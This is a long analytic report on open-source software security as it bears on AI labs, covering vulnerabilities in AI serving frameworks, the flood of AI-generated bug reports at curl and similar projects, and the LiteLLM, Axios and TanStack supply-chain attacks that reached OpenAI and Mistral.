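Antiproof had also found one of the March flaws independently and reported it on 10 March. Another security company, Orca, published the same flaw the next day. This is only one case, but it is the kind of rediscovery Anthropic had in mind when it shortened its deadlines.

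Some of these flaws were more urgent than others. Two of the March flaws were in services that could be open to the network without the user realising it. CERT/CC described one of the May flaws, CVE-2026-7301, as dangerous if an operator exposes the relevant port to the internet. It also acknowledged that the July flaw works only if the operator has enabled the backup system and the attacker can reach the server. A lab that keeps its inference servers on a private network would have some protection from CVE-2026-7301 and the July flaw, although an attacker already inside that network could use them to gain further access.

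The malicious model in the April notice poses a different problem because the operator loads it deliberately. A firewall does not stop an employee from downloading a new model and running it. This flaw matters most to people who run models from strangers. Labs do this for research and comparison, even if they serve only their own models to customers.

A later CERT/CC notice by Cullen mentions a setting that controls whether SGLang uses pickle for messages between its processes. As with Ray's login feature, the maintainers had provided a safer option but had not made it the default when Cullen wrote, presumably because the change could break something for existing users. An operator who knows about the setting can try changing it without waiting for a release.

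### Frequent releases and pinned versions

Developers of AI frameworks release new versions often, so a fix can reach the public soon after somebody writes it. Ray's developers released versions 2.50.0 and 2.51.0 less than three weeks apart in autumn 2025. Version 2.52.0, which included the login feature and browser fix, followed in late November.

But each release also changed how Ray behaves. Version 2.50.0 introduced a different default method for shuffling data, and 2.51.0 turned on a new version of Ray's training system by default. A team still using 2.49 had to accept both changes to get the security fix in 2.52.0, or find the settings that restored the old behaviour. A team halfway through a training run lasting several weeks had good reason to be careful, because a change in data order could affect the results and a slower component could waste a lot of expensive computing time.

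Teams deal with this by pinning, which means telling the installer to use one exact version of a dependency until someone deliberately changes it. Pinning makes results easier to reproduce. Pinning and waiting before an update both give some protection against malicious releases, such as those in the 2026 hijack of the AI library LiteLLM, but both also delay ordinary fixes.

Frameworks also restrict which versions of each other they support. According to one set of release notes, Ray was tied to version 0.10 of vLLM. A lab that runs vLLM through Ray may therefore have to wait for Ray's developers to support a patched version of vLLM, unless it tests the unsupported combination itself.

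The browser flaw in Ray shows how long old versions can remain in use. The fix came out on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, 264 days later, the US agency CISA added Ray's flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) advised users to look for pinned versions in container images, automated test machines, researchers' long-running notebooks, and the files that record a project's exact dependencies. The listing doesn't show how many people still used a vulnerable version, or whether they had pinned it on purpose or forgotten it.

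Pinning can create work for maintainers too. After the ChatGPT incident, users asked redis-py's maintainers to backport the fix to the 4.3 line, the last one that supported Python 3.6. Python's developers had stopped supporting 3.6 more than a year earlier, in December 2021, but Celery, a widely used library for running background tasks, still needed it. In redis-py's *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*, one of the maintainers asked drago-balto to help build a test for the old version. When drago-balto tried, the bug didn't occur with that combination of Python and redis-py, but the maintainer would not call the combination safe after one test.

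### Can a lab's own developers speed things up?

AI companies employ many of the people who write this software, so they can probably often get a fix accepted quickly. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI supplied a patch for redis-py, and Meta repaired Llama Stack, which it owns, in about a month. Anyscale's *Introducing KubeRay v1.5* thanks contributors from xAI, Google Cloud, Nvidia and Alibaba Cloud for their work on KubeRay, the software that runs Ray on Kubernetes. That release added full support for Ray's new authentication. The list doesn't show who wrote which part, but an xAI employee could have helped with the authentication support.

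This influence seems to vary a lot between projects. In the week of the ChatGPT incident, a commenter under drago-balto's report wondered how much OpenAI was paying towards redis-py's upkeep, and nobody answered. Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve still had no fix when Oligo published its report. It was research code, so Microsoft may have had no important system that depended on it. SGLang's list of adopters includes xAI, Nvidia, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, yet its maintainers did not answer several of CERT/CC's reports. A company can use a project heavily without employing anyone who has the authority to publish its releases.

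Anyscale employed engineers and promptly fixed four of the five Ray flaws. It left the fifth because it disagreed that there was anything to fix, not because it lacked money, and a patch from a lab would not have settled that disagreement. Everyone agreed on the redis-py problem, but the maintainers still needed three attempts to fix it properly.

Of these flaws, only the redis-py bug is publicly known to have exposed a frontier lab's users. Meta owned one of the projects affected by ShadowMQ. Anyscale lists OpenAI as a Ray user, and Oligo found keys to OpenAI accounts on other companies' compromised Ray clusters. There is no public evidence that attackers entered a frontier lab through Ray, vLLM or SGLang. Such a lab would probably keep these systems off the internet, but it might not announce a break-in that exposed no customer data.

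## 2025 to 2026: maintainers under a rising load of security reports

Several reports about SGLang got no reply, and an outsider can't tell whether its maintainers disagreed with them, missed them or had no time. The record is much fuller for curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, has for years published details about the security reports it receives. By his rough estimate curl has thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers, so an AI lab almost certainly runs many copies. No company owns the project. Support contracts pay for Stenberg to work on it full time, but in 2025 he said that his colleagues on its seven-person security team might have only three hours a week to spend on curl.

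### What one report costs

Somebody first has to check that the flaw exists. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, lists what comes next. He judges how serious the flaw is, writes a patch, works out when the bug first appeared, writes a public advisory, and discusses all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. How much of this work a report requires depends on what it turns out to describe:

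| Step | Invented flaw | Ordinary bug | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decide whether an attacker could use it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write and test a fix | No | Yes | Yes |
| Find every affected version | No | No | Yes |
| Assign a CVE number and write an advisory | No | No | Yes |
| Time the announcement with a release | No | No | Yes |

A sound report usually takes maintainers longer to handle than a false one. In an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg said that each issue takes hours to days and that better reports take more time. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick, so most of the effort goes into understanding it. For example, a report that arrived one weekend in August 2025 described a problem that appeared reliably only with several hundred transfers running at once. In *Daniel's week*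 of 8 August, Stenberg (2025) wrote that he had spent several hours tracing it to a mistake in how curl keeps track of those transfers.

False reports can also take maintainers a lot of time if they are long and plausible. In *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025, Stenberg mentions one of 736 lines and says that some of that week's claims took substantial time to debunk.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that three or four people each spend 30 minutes to three hours on a report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, so the team faced 12 to 96 hours of reading and checking. A single three-hour report could use up all the time a colleague had for this work that week.

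The decision between "bug" and "vulnerability" is often close. One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a flaw as a vulnerability and then changed his mind, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026. Many AI-written reports describe a strange sequence of options that does make curl misbehave but that no real application would use. An attacker gains nothing from such a bug, but somebody who knows how people use curl has to make that judgement. A mistake affects everyone downstream, who may rush to install an update for an ordinary bug or put off one they need.

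### From invented flaws to real ones

Curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine ones, or about $1,100 each. By then, about a fifth of submissions were "AI slop", reports that a language model had largely made up. In his talk, Stenberg describes one that blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that had never happened, and included debugging output invented by the model as proof. Only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 described real vulnerabilities.

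In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve submissions through HackerOne, the service that handled its reports, and confirmed none of them. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025 says it felt as if he had done nothing but deal with reports. The project stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". The project also moved its reports to GitHub, which Stenberg soon judged a mistake. His *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

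After the rewards ended, the invented reports practically stopped. The tools improved at the same time, so the end of the rewards may not be the cause. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) lists 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Firefox, whose developers told him in an informal social media poll that they were seeing the same flood of better reports. Those projects can't all have ended a bounty in the same month. Poireault's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF also dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected researchers access to stronger models.

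The better reports came in much larger numbers:

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| One week in December 2025 | 12 | None |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | Not given |
| July 2026 | None accepted | None |

Going from two reports a week, 5% of them real vulnerabilities, to seven a week at 15% raises the number of real vulnerabilities from one every ten weeks to about one a week. Reports more than tripled, but the number that needed every step in the first table rose about tenfold. The comparison is rough because it combines the share from April with the rate from May.

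Stenberg usually works about 50 hours a week. In May he wrote that he was working more than ever, that his wife had voiced concern about his workload for the first time, and that he was worried about his colleagues. Halfway to the next release, the team already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce, a record for the project. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as had come through the bounty in six years.

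In July, curl's maintainers took the month off from vulnerability reports. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while, because it let them work on features and documentation again. The rules for organisations that issue CVE numbers require a reply within 72 hours for some critical flaws, and he accepted the small risk of breaking them. He knew of no harm from the break but said it was too early to be sure. An AI lab without a support contract that found a flaw in curl on 1 July would have had to wait a month before anyone accepted its report.

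### What AI companies' scans found in curl

Anthropic offered curl a scan by its Mythos model in spring 2026. Stenberg signed a contract for access through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, but the access was delayed and someone else eventually ran the scan for him. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the team classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but he thought AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

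The yield was small partly because other tools had already found so much. In October 2025 the team finished checking 809 potential issues from two AI security companies, Aisle and ZeroPath, and about 15% were real, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025. The two companies' tools and OpenAI's Codex Security led to 200 to 300 fixes before the Mythos scan began. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and reported 22 issues. As of *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

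Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that open-source projects can join, produced a much longer list. A curl maintainer signed the project up in late October, and on 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Four days later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports. Curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that about 94% of its findings are correct.

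The full count looks rather different. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports these verdicts on all 45:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in the code in 41 cases, or 91%, but correctly judged the danger in 11%. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of the findings a year earlier. The one completely wrong finding came with a suggested patch that would have introduced the flaw it described.

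The maintainers still had to fix all 41 real problems. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

A count of findings also doesn't show that one can matter far more than the rest. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the same scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on the computer of anyone uploading a file to it. The curl team rated its severity high, as it had for only two other flaws since 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. The fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report. Anthropic's new limit for flaws this serious is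 30 days, which curl would have met with only one day to spare, even though an experienced team treated the flaw as urgent.

Aisle has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else, and Stenberg has only praised the company. One likely reason is that its staff do some of the work that other reporters leave to the maintainers. They check the tool's results themselves and have written dozens of changes to curl.

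### Minor flaws in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub. Only reports of high and critical flaws stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so the change removes most embargoes. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help judge reports, write advisories and spot related mistakes that a fix did not address.

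He admits that attackers have slightly longer to exploit each flaw. A fix still normally waits for the next release, which may be weeks away. But a lab has the same information as the attackers and can apply the public fix to its own copy before then.

The curl team also considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but decided against it because a reporter can appeal to the CVE programme, and another organisation would then publish the entry without curl's help.

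### The disputes over libxml2 and FFmpeg

Another maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, had gone further in May 2025. He looked after libxml2, a library for reading XML files that Apple, Google and Microsoft all include in their products. He was an unpaid volunteer and was spending several hours a week on security reports. Under his new policy, he would make every report public immediately and fix the flaw when he had time. "The basic idea is to treat security issues like any other bug," he wrote in a post quoted in Socket's *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports*.

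Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, suggests that three reports filed the day before the announcement by a researcher at a security company may have finally prompted it. In one of them, about a way to crash programs, the researcher asked Wellnhofer for a CVE number and an expected patch date but did not include a patch. Wellnhofer had already fixed about 100 similar bugs and did not think they were critical. Libxml2 appears to have received about $11,000 in donations in total, of which Google gave $10,000.

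Wellnhofer argued that libxml2 had never been good enough for browsers and operating systems, and that companies earning billions from it should improve it or stop using it. Brockmeier accepted the complaint about neglect but pointed out that the project's own website had promoted the library to such users. Michael Catanzaro, a contributor to the GNOME desktop project, feared that attackers would exploit flaws made public before they were fixed. But he also thought that wealthy companies should supply maintainers, and that the deadlines would otherwise pass without fixes.

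Publishing a company's modified code does not necessarily help either. In a comment under Brockmeier's article, a reader called comex compared Apple's public copy of libxml2 with the three-year-old version it was based on. The differences came to 448 kilobytes, mostly unexplained, and many looked related to security. An overworked volunteer probably would not have the patience to go through them all, though an attacker might.

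The policy soon affected how flaws were disclosed. In June 2025, *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2* (Coopersmith, 2025) described five flaws on a public mailing list before fixes were available, so that others could help repair them. Work on the library continued, and in September 2026 *Vulnerabilities fixed in libxml2-2.15.4* (Bonaccorso, 2026) helped users match the latest security fixes to CVE numbers.

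The dispute over FFmpeg, a mostly volunteer-written set of tools for processing video, was about deadlines. Google's AI bug finder, Big Sleep, found a flaw in FFmpeg's code for decoding a 1995 video game. The maintainers fixed it but dismissed it as "CVE slop", according to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google*. In November 2025 they called on Google, which uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, to pay for the work or stop sending bugs. Google Project Zero (2019) applies a 90-day deadline to any "vendor or open source project", and the dispute also concerned Project Zero's newer practice of announcing reports early. FFmpeg's developers had no contract with Google and earned nothing from Chrome. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* says that Mark Atwood, an open-source policy expert, urged Amazon and other large users to stop treating the project like an ordinary vendor.

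Supporters of reporting answer that a flaw is there whether or not anyone mentions it, and that silence protects nobody if attackers can find it too. Stenberg is a maintainer, but he makes this case as firmly as anyone. He wrote that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them leaves users vulnerable, and that criminals can run the same tools. Even a flaw in a decoder for a forgotten game matters if a website will try to open any video that a stranger uploads. (A lab that doesn't need the format can leave that decoder out when it builds FFmpeg, without asking anyone.)

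Maintainers and researchers disagree less than their quarrel suggested. The maintainers' strongest complaint is about who does the work and by when, while the researchers' strongest argument is only that somebody should report the flaw. A finder can satisfy both by sending a good patch. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's official account thanked Anthropic in April 2026 because "there are real patches they sent".

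Mike Hoye, responding to Wellnhofer's policy, proposed that projects publish maintenance terms saying that "access to code is no promise of access to people". Such terms would mostly repeat open-source licences, which usually offer software without any guarantee, but they might make it easier for a volunteer to say no.

### What the surveys measured

Other projects describe similar pressure. OpenSSL's team told Poireault in August 2026 that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In May that year, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were reporting the same flaws after running the same AI tools. Somebody still has to identify the duplicates, even though they need no new fix.

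*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the code changes submitted to them were low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and burnout was the maintainers' main worry. These figures don't contradict Stenberg's statement that slop has gone, because the survey asked about proposed code rather than vulnerability reports, and its category also includes good work written with AI.

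Three-quarters of the maintainers used AI to help check what they received. People who used AI said it cut their review time by more than 40%, but about one in five developers said it slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Those tasks may well include deciding whether an odd bug is a vulnerability.

The foundation also surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 83% were concerned about the work that large numbers of updates bring, but only 44% felt prepared for it. The most common reasons for putting off a fix were the risk of breaking something (28%) and lack of time (22%). ActiveState, whose head wrote the post, sponsored the survey and sells help with this problem. Still, the answers suggest that if maintainers publish fixes faster, many of their users won't be able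 to keep up with the updates.

### What the new money buys

AI companies have offered open-source projects substantial help since the spring of 2026, but much of it is credits for using their models. PiunikaWeb put Anthropic's April commitment at $100 million in credits and donations. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports $4 million in direct donations under the same programme, followed by a new $35 million fund of Claude credits. That fund supports organisations that help maintainers, starting with a few large grants for repairing live flaws, building reusable scanning and patching processes, and preventing whole classes of attack.

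Credits reduce the cost of finding flaws, which is already low. In his talk, Stenberg quoted an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time each, reviewing the findings would cost $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, before any were fixed.

This may be too pessimistic about credits, because the same models can also remove duplicates, reproduce crashes and draft patches. If Anthropic's fund pays for that work, it could save maintainers many hours, but somebody with authority over the project still has to accept the result. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery that makes the same point about AI-written code.

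Trusted reviewers are hard to add quickly. A newcomer has to learn the code, and after Lasse Collin's experience with xz, maintainers have good reason to be wary of strangers who offer to take on some of the work. Paying people the project already trusts would help sooner. By Stenberg's 2025 figures, curl's security team had about 68 hours a week, with 50 from him and three from each of the other six members. Paying two of those six to work 40 hours a week each would more than double that total. Stenberg asks for money to pay more developers.

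Funding is also very uneven. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, took in $2.4 million. Stenberg admits he envies projects whose disastrous bugs brought in enough funding to hire several engineers, as Heartbleed did for OpenSSL. Apple has shipped curl for 25 years but never sponsored it.

New coalitions may supply some of the people maintainers need. Between May and July 2026, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, the security company Chainguard launched Athena, a finance industry group set up OSERA, and Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance. The US government added a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate reports and repairs. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks had contacted the company because AI had found flaws the banks were not equipped to fix. Lightwell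 concentrates on the package versions that Red Hat's business customers run. Such work could get fixes to customers sooner without reducing the number of reports maintainers have to handle.

A lab that depends on curl can meet some of its needs by paying for support. Support customers hear about serious flaws and their fixes before the public does, and can have security fixes backported to the version they run. They also kept their support during the July break. Stenberg had thought the break might persuade worried companies to sign up, but none did.

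## March to May 2026: hijacked packages reach OpenAI

An ordinary flaw does no harm until somebody finds and exploits it. A hijacked package, released through a stolen account or a compromised build, usually attacks the computer that installs it, often during installation. It searches for passwords, keys and access tokens and sends them to the attacker. The attacker still has them after the package is deleted, so the victim has to replace every credential the computer could reach.

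Hijackers also work much faster than the attacker who took over xz Utils. They need only a few minutes of access and can leave the project's public source code untouched. Their releases typically stay available for hours. Users don't have to wait for a maintainer to write a fix, because the previous release is normally clean. But users' protection depends on how well maintainers secure their accounts and build systems, and on the users' own settings for installing new versions.

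### The false PyTorch dependency of December 2022

An early case reached AI developers over Christmas 2022. PyTorch's developers publish nightly builds for people who want changes before the next stable release. On Linux, these builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept in their own package index. Somebody uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. When Python's installer found the name in both places, it installed the package from PyPI.

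PyTorch learned of the problem on 30 December 2022 and warned everyone who had installed a nightly build since the 25th (PyTorch, 2022). The false package uploaded the user's SSH keys, up to 1,000 files from their home folder, and the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. It did this only if a program imported the triton code, which PyTorch did not do by default. Users of the stable version were safe. According to Wiz (2022), the person who made the package denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

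The name was free for anyone to take, so this person did not have to steal an account or break into a build system. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

### LiteLLM and a supplier to the labs

LiteLLM is a Python library that connects applications to AI services from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that a compromise of Trivy had exposed a token, which works like a password for automated uploads.

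Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. A program had to load part of version 1.82.7 before the theft began, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing 1.82.8 was enough. The attackers had added a type of file that Python runs whenever it starts.

According to Trend Micro, the attackers had also made a mistake that caused the malware to keep launching copies of itself until the computer crashed. The company thinks nobody would have noticed the malware otherwise. PyPI received the first of 13 reports 79 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 72 minutes later. PyPI puts the total exposure at two hours and 32 minutes.

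LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for a much shorter time, about 40 minutes, but PyPI's download figures make that hard to believe. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 malicious downloads, which is more than that total even if every download had been malicious. Over the longer period PyPI gives, the normal total would have been about 258,000, so the malicious share was 46%. PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installations took the newest version. The rest had presumably pinned an older one, as LiteLLM's official container image did.

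Some people installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because an AI agent framework or another tool depended on it. AI labs also faced a less direct risk through their suppliers.

One of those companies was Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" hit through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer specific questions about these claims, and it is unclear how Lapsus$ obtained the data.

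Unconfirmed reports suggested that the gang might also have information about the labs' secret projects. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) credits WIRED with the news about Meta. If the reports were right, a lab could have checked every package on its own computers and still lost secrets through a library that a supplier had installed.

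### Axios and OpenAI's signing workflow

A week later, hijackers reached OpenAI through Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published an account of the attack, and Solar Designer (2026) quoted it at length in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list.

About two weeks before the hijack, somebody posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace. It carried the company's branding and had what Saayman later presumed were fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. He then joined a Microsoft Teams video call that appeared to have several people on it. During the call, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took to be a missing part of Teams, which gave the attackers remote control of the computer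 and access to his npm account.

The Hacker News (2026) attributed the operation to UNC1069, a North Korean group. Saayman noted that the method matched one Google had already documented for that group. Datadog Security Labs (2026) judged with reasonable confidence that this attack was unrelated to the LiteLLM attack.

At 00:21 UTC on 31 March the attackers published Axios 1.14.1, which included a malicious dependency called plain-crypto-js. They published a second malicious version, 0.30.4, around 01:00. Users began reporting the problem on GitHub at about the same time, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. At 01:38 another member of the project drew attention to the deleted reports and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15. The first had been available for two hours and 54 minutes.

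That is long enough to catch a company with many automated builds. Suppose that each of a lab's build jobs runs once a day, at a random time, and installs the newest version of Axios. A single job has a 12% chance of running while the malicious version is available. With 20 such jobs, the chance that at least one of them installs it is:

1 − (1 − 2.9/24)²⁰ ≈ 92%

On 10 April, OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that one of its automated jobs had downloaded and run version 1.14.1 of Axios. The job ran on GitHub Actions, a service for testing, building and releasing software, and was part of the signing process for OpenAI's Mac applications. These included ChatGPT Desktop, the coding tool Codex and the web browser Atlas.

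A developer signs an application with a secret key and certificate so that a computer can check who made it. Apple also checks, or "notarizes", Mac applications before macOS will open them without a warning. OpenAI's job had access to the materials for both steps. Someone who stole them could have made a malicious program look like a genuine copy of ChatGPT.

OpenAI thought the malware had probably not copied the certificate, because of when the malware ran and when the job loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and had Apple stop notarizing anything new under the old one. It checked earlier notarizations and its published applications and found no sign of misuse or tampering. It also found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, its other systems or its intellectual property. Mac users had until 8 May to update.

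OpenAI blamed its own configuration. The job referred to a component by a floating tag, which its owner can move to different code at any time, instead of by the fixed identifier of one version. OpenAI also hadn't set a minimum age for packages. A minimum of one day would have kept out a release that npm removed within three hours.

### How attackers published through TanStack's own build process

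TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports. The attacker got permission to publish through the project's own release process, as TanStack's *Postmortem* explains, and did not steal a maintainer's password or npm token.

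The attacker began with a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. TanStack's ordinary test job needed a maintainer's approval before running a newcomer's code. But another job measured how each proposal would affect the size of the libraries. It used a GitHub setting, `pull_request_target`, that skips this approval, and it ran the attacker's code at 11:11 UTC.

The size-measuring job could not publish packages, but it could save files in a cache, which GitHub keeps so later jobs don't have to download everything again. TanStack's release job used the same cache. At 11:29 the size-measuring job saved the altered files there under the label the release job would look for. Two minutes later the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it, so a maintainer who looked at it would have seen nothing suspicious.

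The files stayed there for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job, and the job loaded and ran the attacker's files. npm lets this job publish using a short-lived GitHub token that proves the job's identity, instead of a stored password. The malware found the token in the computer's memory and used it to send malicious packages directly to npm. The project's tests had failed, so the release job skipped its own publishing step, but the malicious packages still appeared.

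None of these techniques was new. A researcher had described the cache problem in 2024, and the attacker had copied the token-reading code from a March 2025 attack, leaving in the credit to the code's author.

Outside researchers reported the packages within about half an hour. TanStack had no alert of its own, and it couldn't withdraw most of the releases because npm doesn't let a project remove a package that others depend on. The maintainers could only mark the releases as deprecated and ask npm to delete them, which npm did later that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. TanStack thought it was lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

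Installing an affected package ran a program that stole credentials. If the victim maintained packages, the program also tried to publish infected versions of them, which made it a worm. It was part of a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud.

The attack infected the French AI company Mistral and led to malicious versions of its packages. Mistral (2026) traced the infection to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages appeared at 22:45 UTC, less than three and a half hours after the first TanStack releases. They didn't work, because they referred to a missing file. A malicious version of Mistral's Python package followed soon afterwards and could run on customers' Linux machines. The malicious npm and Python versions each stayed up for a few hours.

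### The two devices at OpenAI

The TanStack malware also reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, reports that the attackers entered some of the internal source code repositories those employees could use. They copied "limited credential material" from those repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had used the credentials, taken customer data or intellectual property, or altered its software.

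The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, including its iOS, Mac and Windows applications. The Q&A in OpenAI's statement also lists Android. OpenAI did not say whether the attackers copied the certificates along with other credentials. It called replacing them a precaution, as it had in April, but this time gave no reason to think the attackers had missed them.

OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted how its staff could deploy code. Mac users had to update again by 12 June. The deadline for the Axios update had passed three days before the TanStack attack.

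After Axios, OpenAI had sped up its introduction of three kinds of protection:

- stronger safeguards for the credentials in its build systems
- package manager settings such as a minimum age for new releases
- software to check the provenance of new packages, meaning where they came from

The two devices that downloaded the malicious package did not yet have settings that OpenAI says would have blocked it. OpenAI was introducing these settings in stages. Its claim is plausible because the malicious TanStack releases existed for only a few hours, so even a short minimum age for packages would have excluded them.

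The TanStack attack came 41 days after the Axios attack. That is a short time to change how every developer in a large company installs software, and a badly chosen setting can stop people from working. Still, OpenAI controlled this delay because it could set a minimum release age without outside help, whereas users of Log4j and redis-py had to wait for maintainers to produce an official fix.

Both accounts of the damage come from OpenAI, which hired an outside forensics firm each time. The same attack did more harm to Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company, which describes its case as a ransom incident. Outside investigators from Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the production code Grafana delivers to users.

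### What provenance records can show

A provenance record is a signed statement of where a package came from, such as the repository and automated job that produced it. These records help when somebody steals a maintainer's password. If a project always publishes from the same job, users have reason to suspect a new version that arrives without the usual record.

GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the malicious version of Mistral's Python package, 2.4.6, had no matching commit or release job in the public repository. The real releases used PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which accepts uploads from a named job instead of relying on a long-lived token. The malicious upload bypassed this system, which LiteLLM had also adopted after its own hijack.

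The records could not have exposed the TanStack releases in this way. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* describes the releases as authenticated through the legitimate link between npm and TanStack's release job, whose instructions the attacker had not changed. A provenance record would therefore have correctly named TanStack's repository and job, but it could not have shown that the job had loaded poisoned files from its cache. The provenance software that OpenAI was introducing might well have approved these packages, so the minimum release age was probably the more useful protection.

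npm did not require anyone to approve each release, and TanStack concluded that any code running in its release job could obtain permission to publish. PyPI's report on LiteLLM, published more than a month before the TanStack attack, had recommended a GitHub setting that makes a person approve each release. It had also advised projects to avoid `pull_request_target`.

TanStack has since started using the cache more cautiously and letting only core maintainers change its automated jobs, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*. The team also considered refusing pull requests from outsiders but worried that this would put off future maintainers, who often start by contributing small changes.

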